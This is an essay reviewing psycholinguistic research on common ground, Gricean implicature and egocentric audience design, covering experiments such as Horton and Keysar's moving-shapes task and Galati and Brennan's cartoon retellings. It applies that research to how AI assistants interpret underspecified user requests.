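# Egocentric speakers and the limits of inferring what users want from underspecified requests

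## What speakers are expected to tell their listeners

Anyone who asks for something has to guess how much the listener already knows. Philosophers and psychologists have studied that guess since the 1960s, mostly in pairs of people talking to each other. The guess now matters for language models too, because people type requests to them in much the same way. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, includes a question someone asked in Korean about a photograph: "How do I remove this?" The person added only that this part had stayed behind when the ring came off. GPT-5.1 wrote a fuller version, which human annotators checked against the picture. In that version, the person asks how to completely remove the metal fitting that stays in place once a white ceiling hook is off.

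An assistant that gets the short version of the question has to work out what "this" is, what it was part of, and that the person wants to remove it rather than hang something new on it. A friend standing in the room could work all that out by looking up. The photograph may also leave out some of what the assistant needs. The person may care a great deal about not cracking the ceiling, but neither version of the question mentions it. Should the assistant conclude that the ceiling doesn't matter?

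### Reading meaning into an omission

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of when listeners may draw a conclusion from something left out. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) starts from the idea that people in conversation usually share some purpose, and that each expects the other to say what the purpose requires at that moment. Grice called this the cooperative principle and split it into maxims. Speakers should have evidence for what they say, keep it relevant and put it clearly. The maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and no more informative than that. (Grice had doubts about the second half, since saying too much might only waste time.) In Grice's example, a mechanic who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

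In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a trip through France, would like to visit C on the way, and asks B where C lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less than A needs, and A has no reason to think B is being unhelpful, so A concludes that B doesn't know which town C lives in. In another, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and praises only the pupil's English and attendance. The teacher must know more than that, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

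Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. The listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and then looks for the belief that would make the omission sensible. Grice wrote that the listener does this by drawing on the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and other background knowledge. Both people must have all of this available, and both must know or assume that they do.

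The ceiling-hook question probably fails that last requirement. B and the teacher both know that they have said too little, but the person with the photograph may not. Psychologists call speakers egocentric, without implying selfishness, when they choose words based on their own knowledge and don't adjust for what the listener doesn't know. The closest case in Grice is a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim and so can mislead people. But a listener who treats an egocentric speaker's omission as deliberate will infer a meaning the speaker didn't intend.

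Grice's first explanation for why we should expect speakers to follow the maxims was that they plainly do, having learned to as children. He called this answer dull and hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about communicating, but he wasn't certain that he could. So the expectation rests largely on an observation about how people behave, which experiments can check.

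### What both people know

Common ground is what speaker and listener both know and both take to be shared, while privileged information is what only one of them knows or can see. Clark and Marshall illustrate the difference in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981). Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night, and they discuss it. After Bob leaves, Ann sees the late edition, which corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Later she asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Her phrase is accurate, but Bob will most likely think of the wrong film because the correction is privileged information.

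In another version of the story, Bob has seen the correction too, and Ann knows it, but he has no way of knowing that she has seen it. He is still very likely to think she means the film they talked about. Clark and Marshall kept adding layers of this kind (Ann has to know that Bob knows that Ann knows, and so on) and found no point at which the list could safely stop. Yet people choose a phrase like "the movie showing tonight" in a few seconds. To explain this, Clark and Marshall proposed that speakers look for one good piece of evidence instead of checking the whole list. If Ann and Bob had read the correction side by side, each seeing that the other was looking, they could treat the new title as shared knowledge without further checks. Belonging to the same community can also provide this evidence. Two people who know that they are both educated Americans can assume they both know that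 George Washington was the first president.

Speakers can misjudge what is common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, distinguishes what a group really believes in common from what one speaker presupposes, which in the simplest case is whatever that speaker believes to be common. The two can differ only if somebody has a false belief. An unhelpful utterance therefore doesn't prove that the speaker was egocentric, since the speaker may have thought about the listener and been mistaken. Nor is a helpful utterance proof that the speaker thought about the listener. Ann might use a phrase that Bob understands only because it was the first one that came to her. *Unconfounding Common Ground* therefore proposes that experiments keep the information the same and vary only whether the two people share it. Without that control, an apparent effect of common ground may come from the information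 alone.

Psychologists use the term "audience design" for shaping an utterance to suit what a particular listener knows and needs. For example, an adult may call a Pomeranian a "dog" when talking to a small child (Ferreira, 2019, *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production*). That adjustment is fairly easy because the adult knows before speaking that the listener is a child.

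An assistant usually has less to go on than a friend would. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, distinguishes communal common ground, which comes from sharing a cultural community, from personal common ground, which comes from experiencing things together. Clark argues that chatbots can establish only limited personal common ground with anyone because they lack human biographies. Clark also holds that the only community English-speaking chatbots share with people is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons. This second claim looks too strong, since current models can discuss leptons. The lack of shared history is a more serious problem for requests, because people rely on shared history when they write "this" or "the usual way".

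### Settling the meaning together

Grice's examples mostly involve a speaker who delivers a finished sentence and a listener who interprets it. Listeners do more in ordinary conversation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied conversation with a task that Robert Krauss and colleagues had devised in the 1960s, in which a director describes an item and a matcher has to pick it out. In each of eight pairs of students, an opaque screen separated the director from the matcher, and both had the same 12 abstract Tangram figures. The matcher had to arrange one set in the same order as the director's while the two talked freely. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

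One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round, the director called it "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Matchers contributed a good deal by asking for more description, which they did at least once in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. Krauss and a colleague had found earlier that directors shorten their descriptions in this way only if the matcher can speak in return.

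Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe grounding as a process in which one person presents an utterance, the other gives evidence of having understood it, and they continue until both believe the understanding is good enough for current purposes. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask for the rest. Speakers can also do this because they are short of time or don't know what the listener knows.

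This complicates Grice's inference. A speaker who expects questions does not need to put everything into the first sentence, so an omission may only mean that the speaker is waiting for the listener to ask. An assistant that acts on the first message without asking anything treats the start of an exchange as a complete instruction.

### Missing information and double meanings

A request is underspecified if it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to do what the user wants, and ambiguous if its wording can be read in more than one way. "Book me a table for Friday" is clear English, but it is underspecified if nobody has mentioned a restaurant. A request can be both, as "How do I remove this?" is for an assistant that can't see the photograph.

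Papers disagree about how ambiguity relates to underspecification. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words and references as a type of underspecification. Many people would call the question in its title ambiguous, since more than one competition goes by that name. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, likewise has "ambiguous" and "missing" as two forms of underspecification, while *LHAW* (2026) lists underspecification as one of two types of ambiguity. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two and study only underspecification. They define a problem as underspecified if everything known so far still leaves more than one possible answer. For example, if we know only that an animal can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification is the smallest number of further facts that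 would settle the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of the language, from underspecification, which arises between a request and its context. This distinction fits best with the idea of common ground. The same words can be complete in one setting, as the question is for the friend under the ceiling hook, and incomplete in another.

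It is useful to distinguish ambiguous requests from incomplete ones, because a double meaning leaves a trace in the wording but a missing requirement may not. In *AM-Bench*, agents whose instructions lacked a constraint finished slightly more tasks than agents with the full instructions (by half a percentage point), but every run they finished broke the constraint.

Some omissions do no harm because the user has no preference. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, distinguishes users who leave a preference unstated from users who don't have one. Someone who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" is in the second group. But both kinds of user can send the same message, and then only an assumption about how people talk can help the assistant decide which kind sent it.

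### From words to a goal

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives that assumption a precise place:

P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is how likely each goal is once the assistant has read the request. The middle term is the speaker model, an assumption about how likely each wording is given what the speaker wants. The last term is how likely the goal was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant calculates the right side for every possible goal and rescales the results to add up to one. If people who care about their ceilings nearly always mention them, silence is strong evidence that this person doesn't care, but it is no evidence if they mention them no more often than anyone else would.

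A common choice of speaker model comes from the rational speech act framework, a mathematical version of Grice's ideas. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out its basic speaker rule:

P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(meaning | words) − cost(words)])

P_literal is the belief of an imaginary listener who takes words at face value and infers nothing from what the speaker left out. The speaker prefers words that lead this listener to the right meaning, but also words that take less effort to produce, such as shorter ones. The number α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best wording. When α is zero, the speaker picks at random, and as α grows, the speaker gets closer to choosing the best wording every time.

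In Degen's running example, Alex may have eaten any number of four cookies, from none to all, with equal probability. A literal listener who hears "Alex ate some of the cookies" gives one, two, three and four a 25% chance each, because "some" is true even if Alex ate them all. If the listener heard "all", they would be certain that Alex ate four. With no costs and α at 1, a speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20% of the time. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true option. A listener who knows this and hears "some" should therefore lower the chance of four from 25% to about 6%. If the speaker would have said "some" in all four cases, the chance should stay at 25%.

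Prior beliefs matter as well. If everyone knows that Alex usually eats the whole plate, four can remain the most likely answer even after the speaker says "some". Early evidence that Degen cites suggests that people give such beliefs less weight here than the formula does.

The model has predicted listeners' interpretations well in small games. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes an experiment in which people divided $100 between the possible meanings of a word, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. In other studies, experimenters varied how quickly a speaker could type, and listeners allowed for the difficulty as the model predicts. But Goodman and Frank say that their early work collected judgments about what speakers would say, but only in extremely restricted tasks, and that most later work has modeled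 listeners. Good predictions about listeners show that people expect speakers to be informative, but leave open whether speakers are.

The informative-speaker assumption models speakers as saying what the listener needs, so an omission is evidence about the speaker's goal. Goodman and Frank call listeners' assumptions about the rationality of speakers "perhaps optimistic" and ask how to square the model with the large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and prone to error. An assistant that relies on the assumption needs to know how often speakers are informative in this sense. It also needs to know when in planning they consider the listener, because speakers who plan from their own point of view and check for the listener's needs only afterwards may skip the check when they are in a hurry.

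## Describing moving shapes under time pressure

In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) tested when speakers consider the listener by giving some speakers too little time to check what they had planned to say.

In an experiment in Haywood's *Optimal Design in Language Production* (2004), a speaker and a listener sat at one computer with a barrier between them, so that each saw only half of the screen. On each trial, two objects appeared on the speaker's half. One of them, the target, moved across to the listener's half and sometimes changed on the way, while the other stayed where it was. The speaker had to describe the target so that the listener could decide whether it had changed.

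On the critical trials, the target and the stationary object had something in common. For instance, both might be circles, with the target the larger of the two. A speaker who sees both will naturally call the target "the large circle", but "large" is not much use to a listener who sees only one circle. Horton and Keysar recorded how often speakers used words like "large" and "small" that depended on the comparison.

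They told half of the speakers that the listener could see the stationary object on every trial, which made it common ground, and told the rest that the listener never saw it, which made it privileged information. They also pressed half of the speakers to start talking within 1.5 seconds of the objects appearing, and let the others start when they were ready. The listener was a confederate, someone working with the experimenters while posing as a participant.

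Speakers who could take their time used fewer comparison words when the listener couldn't see the comparison shape, but hurried speakers used them equally often whether or not the listener could see it.

### What the two models predict

Horton and Keysar set up the experiment to decide between two models. On the early adjustment view, common ground helps shape an utterance from the start. A speaker who knows that the listener can't see the smaller circle ignores it and plans to say "the circle".

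In the monitoring and adjustment model, which Horton and Keysar developed from earlier work by Brown and Dell, speakers first plan what to say using everything they can see. A speaker who can see a second, smaller circle plans to say "large" regardless of who is listening. The speaker then checks the plan against common ground, notices that the listener can't see the smaller circle, and drops the word. This check takes effort and competes for attention with whatever else the speaker is doing. A speaker in a hurry may start talking before finishing it.

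| Speakers | Early adjustment predicts | Monitoring and adjustment predicts | What speakers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unhurried | Fewer comparison words when the shape is private | Fewer comparison words when the shape is private | Fewer when private |
| Hurried | Fewer comparison words when the shape is private | No difference | No difference |

Both models can explain the unhurried speakers, so the evidence for monitoring and adjustment has to come from the hurried ones. Horton and Keysar thought the hurried speakers followed their original plans, while the unhurried speakers had time to edit theirs. They concluded that if the monitoring and adjustment model is right, "there is no audience design in utterance planning", and speakers adapt to the listener only by correcting a plan they have already made.

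Horton and Keysar expected most utterances to suit the listener even when speakers plan from their own view. Two people in the same room mostly see the same things, so a description that works for the speaker will usually work for the listener too. If it doesn't, the listener can ask, as Haywood points out. Planning this way takes little effort and fails mainly when the two people know different things.

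### Separating what is shared from what is merely known

A year later, in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, Keysar used a story about buying flowers to show why experiments should vary only whether information is shared. Keysar had gestured at a display of many different flowers and asked the florist, "How much is that flower?" The florist immediately gave the price of a bird of paradise, which stood out. She may have reasoned that this flower was the obvious one for both of them, or it may simply have caught her eye.

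Keysar makes the problem precise with a short definition. A and B mutually know some fact *p* if the following statement, *q*, is true:

*q*: A and B know that *p* and that *q*.

The statement refers to itself, which saves writing out the endless layers of "Ann knows that Bob knows" that Clark and Marshall worried about. It also splits common ground into the fact, *p*, and the knowledge that the fact is shared, *q*. An experiment may show that someone used *p* without showing that *q* mattered. Keysar argues that we should then prefer the simpler explanation, that the person used the fact because they knew it.

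Keysar applied this to an experiment in which Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) showed people a picture of Ronald Reagan, then president, with his budget director, David Stockman. When asked, "You know who this man is, don't you?", people tended to take "this man" to be Reagan. When asked, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", they tended to choose Stockman. They seemed to be working out whom the questioner could expect them to recognize, but they could have given the same answers by consulting only their own memories, in which Reagan was more familiar. To rule that out, Keysar would want to vary whether the questioner came from the same community as the person answering.

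Some studies had already separated what speakers know from what they believe about the listener. Fussell and Krauss (1992) first established that participants expected men to be more familiar with tools and women with kitchen utensils, then had people describe objects for either a man or a woman. A speaker knows the same things about a wrench whoever is listening, so a longer description for a woman would have to come from a belief about the listener.

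In the moving-shapes experiment, the smaller circle is on the speaker's half of the screen in both conditions, and only the speaker's belief about what the listener can see changes. So when unhurried speakers said "large" less often to a listener who couldn't see the smaller circle, they must have been using common ground. The results without time pressure are good evidence that people adapt to a listener when they have time, even though the experiment is famous as evidence of egocentric speakers.

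The criterion is less helpful for the hurried speakers. It covers when a difference between conditions can count as evidence that people used common ground, but hurried speakers showed no difference, which could have several causes. They may have planned without considering the listener at all, as Horton and Keysar believed, or they may have tried to consider the listener and run out of time. Neither explanation is obviously simpler, because speakers consult common ground at some point in both, and the only difference is when.

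### What else hurry might disrupt

As Haywood explains it, Horton and Keysar assumed that making the initial plan takes no mental effort, while monitoring and correcting it does. Hurry would remove the correction and leave the plan unchanged only if that assumption holds. Commenting on the experiment in *Common ground and everyday language use*, Polichak and Gerrig (1998) pointed out that hurry could also interfere with working out what is common ground in the first place. On Clark and Marshall's account, a speaker has to judge whether both people can see an object, have seen it, or could easily see it, and that judgment presumably takes some time.

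Speakers might normally take the listener into account from the start and stop doing so under a deadline. If so, how they speak under a deadline would not show how they normally plan what to say. Haywood adds that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had already suggested in 1986 that time pressure could change how speakers refer to things, and doubts that the experiment does more than confirm this.

One detail of the design gives Horton and Keysar's view some support. The experimenters had told speakers that the listener saw the comparison shape every time, or never saw it, so speakers didn't have to work out what the listener could see on each trial. The difficult part of Clark and Marshall's judgment was therefore already done before the shapes appeared, and it is a little surprising that 1.5 seconds was too short to use that information.

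Still, speakers can know something about a listener without using it when they form a sentence. In Ferreira's account of audience design, the source of the Pomeranian example, facts known beforehand can shape the first pass at an utterance, while other adjustments wait for a later pass. But speakers influence that first pass by deliberately controlling which parts of the meaning they put into words. If a deadline weakens that control, they will say "large" even though adjustment normally happens early. The objection therefore still holds, but it now concerns the effort of using what one knows about the listener more than the effort of finding it out.

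*Speaking with common ground: from principles to processes in pragmatics*, a reply by Keysar and Horton (1998), contrasts principles with processes in its title. *Language Users as Problem Solvers* (Keysar, 1998), a chapter about listeners, makes a similar contrast. It argues that people have an intuitive theory of how they ought to communicate, which includes taking the other person's perspective. But they first interpret words from their own perspective, because that is quick and nearly automatic. They then try to follow their theory, which is slower and takes place if they have attention to spare.

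If speakers work the same way, the fact that they should consider the listener, and often do, doesn't show that they do so while planning what to say. This is a fair warning against inferring a mental process from a principle of good conversation. But it doesn't answer the question about time pressure, because Polichak and Gerrig's alternative is also a claim about processes. The deadline experiment can't decide between the two explanations by itself, because both predict the same hurried speech.

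The task may also have given speakers little reason to try. Their mistake was to include a word the listener didn't need, which most listeners can cope with. Such a word can occasionally mislead. A listener who expects every word to be informative, as Grice's maxim of quantity suggests, might wonder what "large" was meant to rule out, particularly in a game about spotting changes. But including it does little harm compared with leaving out the one detail that identifies an object. In Haywood's own experiments, where people described cards and other objects, speakers adapted their word order and syntax to the listener only when it was obvious how to make themselves easier to understand. Horton and Keysar's speakers probably didn't find it obvious that dropping "large" would help anyone.

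Haywood also suspects that confederates may give unusual feedback, because they have heard the same kind of description from many speakers and don't need the information. Speakers might make more effort for a listener who does need it, and later work with real partners provides some evidence that speakers adjust early.

These objections matter less to a listener who only wants to interpret what a speaker has said. Suppose the listener hears "the large circle" and wonders whether the speaker is comparing the circle with something they can both see. "Large" is some evidence of this if the speaker is unhurried, because unhurried speakers used such words more often when the comparison was shared. It is no evidence if the speaker is hurried, because the word was equally likely in both cases. A listener applying Bayes' rule therefore needs different models for hurried and unhurried speakers, whether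 hurry prevents a late check or an early adjustment.

### Eye movements and repairs

A deadline shows what speakers do when some mental process is cut short, but gives little idea of what that process was. To follow planning as it happened, researchers turned to eye tracking, which records what people look at from moment to moment. Barr reviewed the parallel debate about listeners and found that studies done before eye tracking had offered almost no insight into when people use the other person's perspective.

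In *Watching the eyes when talking about size*, Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2006) had pairs of participants take turns telling each other which picture to click on. On the critical trials, the display included a contrast picture that differed from the target only in size. The time at which speakers looked at the contrast picture predicted how they would mention size. Some speakers said "the small triangle", while others added the size word afterwards, as in "the triangle... small one". In the first of two experiments, speakers who put the size word after the noun had looked at the contrast picture later.

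People evidently begin talking before they have finished planning, so they mention late what they notice late. This makes it harder to separate an initial plan from a later correction. A speaker who says "The triangle... small one" may have checked the phrase, found it ambiguous and fixed it, or may simply have seen the other triangle too late to mention size sooner. A repair therefore isn't proof that someone planned egocentrically and then checked the plan against common ground.

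The same results suggest that when Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers used a word like "large", they had time to compare the target with a second shape. A speaker who calls a circle "large" because of a smaller one must have noticed the smaller one. Speakers with a private comparison shape still failed to act on the fact that the listener couldn't see it. This fits the idea that people can use their own view faster than their knowledge of someone else's, but it leaves open whether that knowledge normally becomes available during planning or afterwards.

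English word order also made the shapes task hard for speakers who correct themselves late. "Large" comes before "circle", so a speaker has to catch the unneeded word almost immediately, and there is no useful way to take it back once it has been said. A late check could still fix a description that says too little, because the speaker can add the missing word at the end, as people did with "small one". Horton and Keysar's measure may therefore make late checking look less effective than it is in conversations where the usual mistake is leaving out a needed word.

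In *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Audience Design*, Gann (2012) tested how quickly speakers adapt to new common ground. Speakers often used a repair to add the new information to what they were saying, and Gann concluded that they had trouble adjusting their perspective. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus's results suggest some caution about that conclusion, because late attention can also produce a repair. Either way, Gann's speakers often began a description before they had adapted it.

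In a second experiment, Gann had speakers build up routine ways of describing things during a training phase. Afterwards, they still relied heavily on these routines and often gave descriptions that didn't fit the object they meant. Poor descriptions can thus come from habit as well as hurry, since a phrase that has worked many times before comes to mind first. Gann also found evidence that speakers planned differently depending on how the situation let them interact with their listeners. This agrees with Clark and Brennan's view that speakers leave some of the work of communicating to be done together with the listener.

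The most direct challenge to monitoring and adjustment comes from Vanlangendonck and colleagues (2013), who tracked speakers' eyes while pairs of participants played a describing game. On critical trials, the speaker could see competitor objects that the listener couldn't. Vanlangendonck and colleagues found that speakers distinguished these private objects from shared ones early in planning, and found no evidence that adapting the description took extra planning time. If speakers planned from their own view and corrected the plan later, they should have treated private and shared objects alike at first, and then needed extra time to adapt the description.

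The early distinction is stronger evidence than the failure to find a delay, because a quick check might add too little time to detect. Speakers could still notice early that an object is private and let it influence their words. Even so, the early distinction is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the model, such as Barr and Keysar's (2006), which assigned common ground to an adjustment stage that "imposes no constraint on production or comprehension processes per se" (quoted in *Audience design*, a University of Edinburgh teaching page).

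Keysar's chapter on listeners contains a looser version of the model, in which the check against the other person's perspective need not wait until the egocentric interpretation is complete. The two processes may run in parallel, with the egocentric one usually faster. Keysar warned that speakers may not solve their problem in the way listeners do, but if the idea carries over, early signs of attention to the listener would no longer count against the model. However, the model would then be hard to distinguish from its rivals. In some of these, speakers combine both perspectives from the start and give each a different weight. Vanlangendonck and colleagues favored a model of this general kind, in which several sources of information constrain planning at once.

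The results are reasonably consistent if speakers can use information about a listener early in planning but need some time or attention to do so. Vanlangendonck and colleagues' speakers could then have used it from early on, while Horton and Keysar's speakers would have relied on their own view of the screen because of the 1.5-second deadline. Polichak and Gerrig proposed a similar explanation. Testing it would require tracking the eyes of hurried and unhurried speakers while varying only whether the listener can see the comparison shape.

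Speakers could also adapt quickly by relying on memory. The University of Edinburgh page describes a view on which people rarely search deliberately through what they share with someone. Instead, information strongly associated with a person comes to mind when they talk to that person, and they take it as shared. A speaker could then choose a phrase that suits an old friend without planning for the friend or checking the phrase afterwards. Speakers in the shapes task had no such help, because only the experimenter's instruction connected the listener with the comparison shape. People may therefore be more egocentric in this task than when they talk to friends about familiar things.

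Researchers still disagree about timing in listeners, too. Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, suggest that this disagreement may have persisted because most of the evidence involves one kind of perspective difference, where the listener sees everything the speaker sees and more. In Horton and Keysar's private condition, the speaker saw the extra object instead and had to ignore it. A person asking for help is often in a different position, because they may have to mention something that seems too obvious to say.

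## Retelling stories and matching cards with a real partner

A speaker telling a story about a stabbing may not mention that the attacker used a knife, because most listeners will assume it. If the attacker used an ice pick, listeners won't guess that. *Language in dialogue*, Kuhlen and Brennan's (2012) review of studies that use confederates, describes an experiment that Brown and Dell (1987) built on this difference.

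### An ice pick instead of a knife

Brown and Dell's speakers retold short stories in which a character used either a typical instrument or an unusual one, such as an ice pick. Some listeners followed along with pictures that showed the instrument, and others had none. Only the listeners without pictures needed to hear about the ice pick, so speakers who adjusted to their listener should have mentioned it more often to that group.

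Speakers mentioned unusual instruments more often than typical ones, and earlier in the sentence. But they mentioned the unusual ones just as often whether or not the listener could see them. Brown and Dell concluded that speakers say what is easiest for them to say, which also happens to help listeners in general. On this view, which Horton and Keysar later built on, speakers consider what a particular listener doesn't know only afterwards, as a repair.

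Brown and Dell's listeners were two confederates who heard the same stories over and over during 80 sessions. Kuhlen and Brennan argue that the confederates must have known the stories better than the speakers did, and may have shown it in how they nodded or responded. If so, the speakers may have ignored their listeners' needs because these listeners didn't need help understanding. The suspicion is reasonable, but nobody measured the confederates' feedback, and Brown recalled that it had seemed natural.

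In *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices*, Lockridge and Brennan (2002) repeated the experiment with real listeners. This time, speakers were more likely to mention an unusual instrument when the listener had no picture, and more likely to mention it early, in the same clause as the verb. They were also more likely to introduce it to these listeners as something new ("an ice pick"), whereas they tended to use "the" with listeners who could see it.

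The position of the instrument is the main reason to think these speakers considered the listener early. A speaker who notices the problem only after describing the stabbing can still add "he used an ice pick", but only in a later clause. Lockridge and Brennan's speakers more often put the instrument in the clause about the stabbing, so they must have allowed for the missing picture before they finished that clause. They also had to choose between "an" and "the" before they said the noun.

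However, a storyteller can usually pause before a sentence, so some speakers could have planned to leave out the ice pick, silently checked the plan and added the ice pick before they started talking. Word order shows what speakers had decided by the time they spoke, but little about how they decided it. Vanlangendonck and colleagues' eye-tracking results are better evidence on that point.

Kuhlen and Brennan think the confederates caused the difference between the two experiments, because the procedures were otherwise almost identical. They also cite experiments in which speakers told stories less vividly to a distracted listener than to an attentive one, showing that listeners' behavior can affect what speakers say. They think a confederate who knows too much is a bigger problem than one whom participants recognize as a confederate. In one experiment on how listeners interpret speech, 47%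 of participants guessed that their partner was a confederate, and their results were similar to everyone else's.

Still, the explanation relies on comparing two separate groups of speakers, years apart. Speakers also sometimes adjust even when their listener is a confederate. In the moving-shapes experiment, those with enough time used fewer unneeded size words. Lockridge and Brennan's evidence that speakers adjust doesn't depend on whether this explanation is right, because they compared listeners with and without pictures within their own experiment.

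### The same cartoon, three times

Speakers find a story easier to tell the second time. If they also shorten it, they may be doing so because the listener has heard it before, or only to save themselves effort. To find out which, experimenters need to have some speakers retell the story to someone who hasn't heard it.

In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue* (2000), Bard, Anderson and colleagues studied how clearly speakers pronounced the names of landmarks on maps. Speakers pronounced a name less clearly the second time, even though they were now talking to someone who hadn't heard it. They seemed to rely on their own familiarity with the name. But Galati and Brennan point out in *Attenuating information in spoken communication* (2010) that no speaker in that study introduced the same name twice to the same listener. Speakers might have been even less clear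 with a listener who already knew the name.

Galati and Brennan added the missing comparison. Each of 20 speakers watched a Road Runner cartoon lasting about three minutes and then told the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. The new listener heard the second telling from some speakers and the third from others. Galati and Brennan were mainly interested in the two retellings, where the speaker had told the story before and only the listener's knowledge differed.

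Speakers mentioned fewer events when they retold the story to the same listener than to a new one. The difference was 2.5 percentage points, or about two of the 85 events that Galati and Brennan counted. Speakers also used almost one word fewer per event and tended to give less detail. Their own familiarity with the story seemed to matter much less. When they told it to a second new listener, they mentioned about as many events as they had the first time and used about as many words.

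Two events out of 85 is a small difference, but the instructions discouraged speakers from leaving anything out. Galati and Brennan had asked them to give as much detail as possible every time, and had told everyone that the listeners would take a memory test. Speakers still left things out when the listener had already heard them.

The evidence on pronunciation is weaker. Galati and Brennan took words that a speaker had used in all three tellings and asked 40 other students to rate how clear each version was on a scale from 1 to 5. Words from the retelling to a new listener averaged 3.67, against 3.38 for the retelling to the same listener. This suggests speakers made some effort for the new listener, contrary to what Bard and colleagues concluded. But the difference was only marginally significant when Galati and Brennan tested whether it held across words, and speakers did not take measurably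 longer to say the words to a new listener.

Galati and Brennan think their speakers could adjust because they had so little to keep track of. They accept that a detailed model of what a listener knows would take too much effort to consult before every phrase. But these speakers needed only what Galati and Brennan call a "one-bit" model, which records whether the listener has heard the story before. Speakers who know a yes-or-no fact like this in advance can keep it in mind with almost no effort and use it from the start of planning. Similarly, a bilingual person talking to someone who speaks only English has no trouble sticking to English.

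Lockridge and Brennan's speakers also needed only one fact, whether the listener had the picture. In *Encoding Motion Events During Language Production*, Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2022) give another example, an earlier experiment of theirs in which speakers described short scenes, such as a butterfly flying from a lamppost to a chair. Speakers mostly left out the lamppost if the listener had already seen the butterfly there, and nearly always included it if the listener had seen nothing. But a listener who had seen nothing was missing the whole scene, so speakers may have mentioned the lamppost only because they were saying more about everything.

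The one-bit proposal is harder to reconcile with two of the experiments that made speakers look egocentric. Brown and Dell's listeners either had the pictures or didn't, which should be an easy fact to use, but it made no difference to how often speakers mentioned the ice pick. Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers also ignored a simple fact that they knew beforehand. Both experiments used confederates, and the second also had a deadline, which might explain the results. But speakers evidently don't always use a fact about the listener, even when it is simple. Galati and Brennan also say that their storytelling task could not directly show when in planning speakers adjusted.

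### Names that two people share

Speakers retelling the cartoon were less consistent about how they worded an event than about whether they mentioned it, and they did not reliably match their wording to the listener. One speaker did, telling her first listener that "the rock backfires", telling the second that it "ricochets back into him", and returning to "backfires" when she retold the story to the first. A story involves dozens of wording choices, and knowing that someone has heard it before doesn't help a speaker remember which words they heard.

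People do remember some wordings when they had to work them out together. Brennan and Clark (1996) used the term "conceptual pact" for an agreement between two people to see an object in a certain way, which they keep up by reusing the same name for it. The director who ended up calling a Tangram figure "the ice skater" had made such a pact with the matcher.

*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* (Horton and Brennan, 2016) describes an experiment by Stellmann and Brennan (1993) in which two pairs of people in neighboring rooms matched the same 12 Tangram figures for four rounds. One pair came to call a certain figure "the bell bottomed jumper", and the other pair called it "the anchor". Then they swapped partners. Although her pair's short name had worked most recently with her old partner, the director from the first pair told her new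 partner that the figure "looks like maybe a person jumping in the air", wearing bell bottoms, and added that "it could be a candle".

She phrased this tentatively before the new partner had said anything about the figure, so she wasn't reacting to a misunderstanding. The new partner couldn't see a jumper, and they settled on "anchor". In the other room, the other pair needed 27 turns to settle on a hybrid of both names. When the original partners worked together again four rounds later, they immediately went back to their old names. If speakers had linked each figure only with the name they had used last, the first director would have kept saying "anchor". Horton and Brennan conclude that people's memories of a name include something about the partner they used it with.

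Listeners expect their partners to keep to these pacts. In an experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003), which Kuhlen and Brennan describe, listeners took longer to find an object when a partner switched for no apparent reason from the name the two had been using to a new one. The same new name caused no delay if a new partner used it.

Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus (2012) studied what speakers do with names that only they know. Speakers learned names for a set of shapes, and their partners learned only some of those names. Speakers used names more often when their partner also knew them. They sometimes used names their partner didn't know, which looks egocentric on its own, but they usually added a description of the shape.

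A speaker who uses a private name and then describes the shape may have added the description only after remembering that the partner doesn't know the name. Or the speaker may have planned to give both, so that the partner could find the shape and learn its name at the same time. The partner could find the shape in either case. The private name alone would therefore be poor evidence that the speaker forgot about the partner.

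### Remembering who has the birds

Clark and Marshall suggested that people keep track of what they share with whom by keeping something like a diary of events, with a record of who was present. Horton and Gerrig (2005) question this in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*. Suppose Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job. To keep a complete diary, each person there would have to note that all the others had heard and understood. Horton and Gerrig think it more likely that people remember whatever they happened to notice, such as Alan looking shocked or David laughing. If nobody noticed Claire, they may later forget that she knows.

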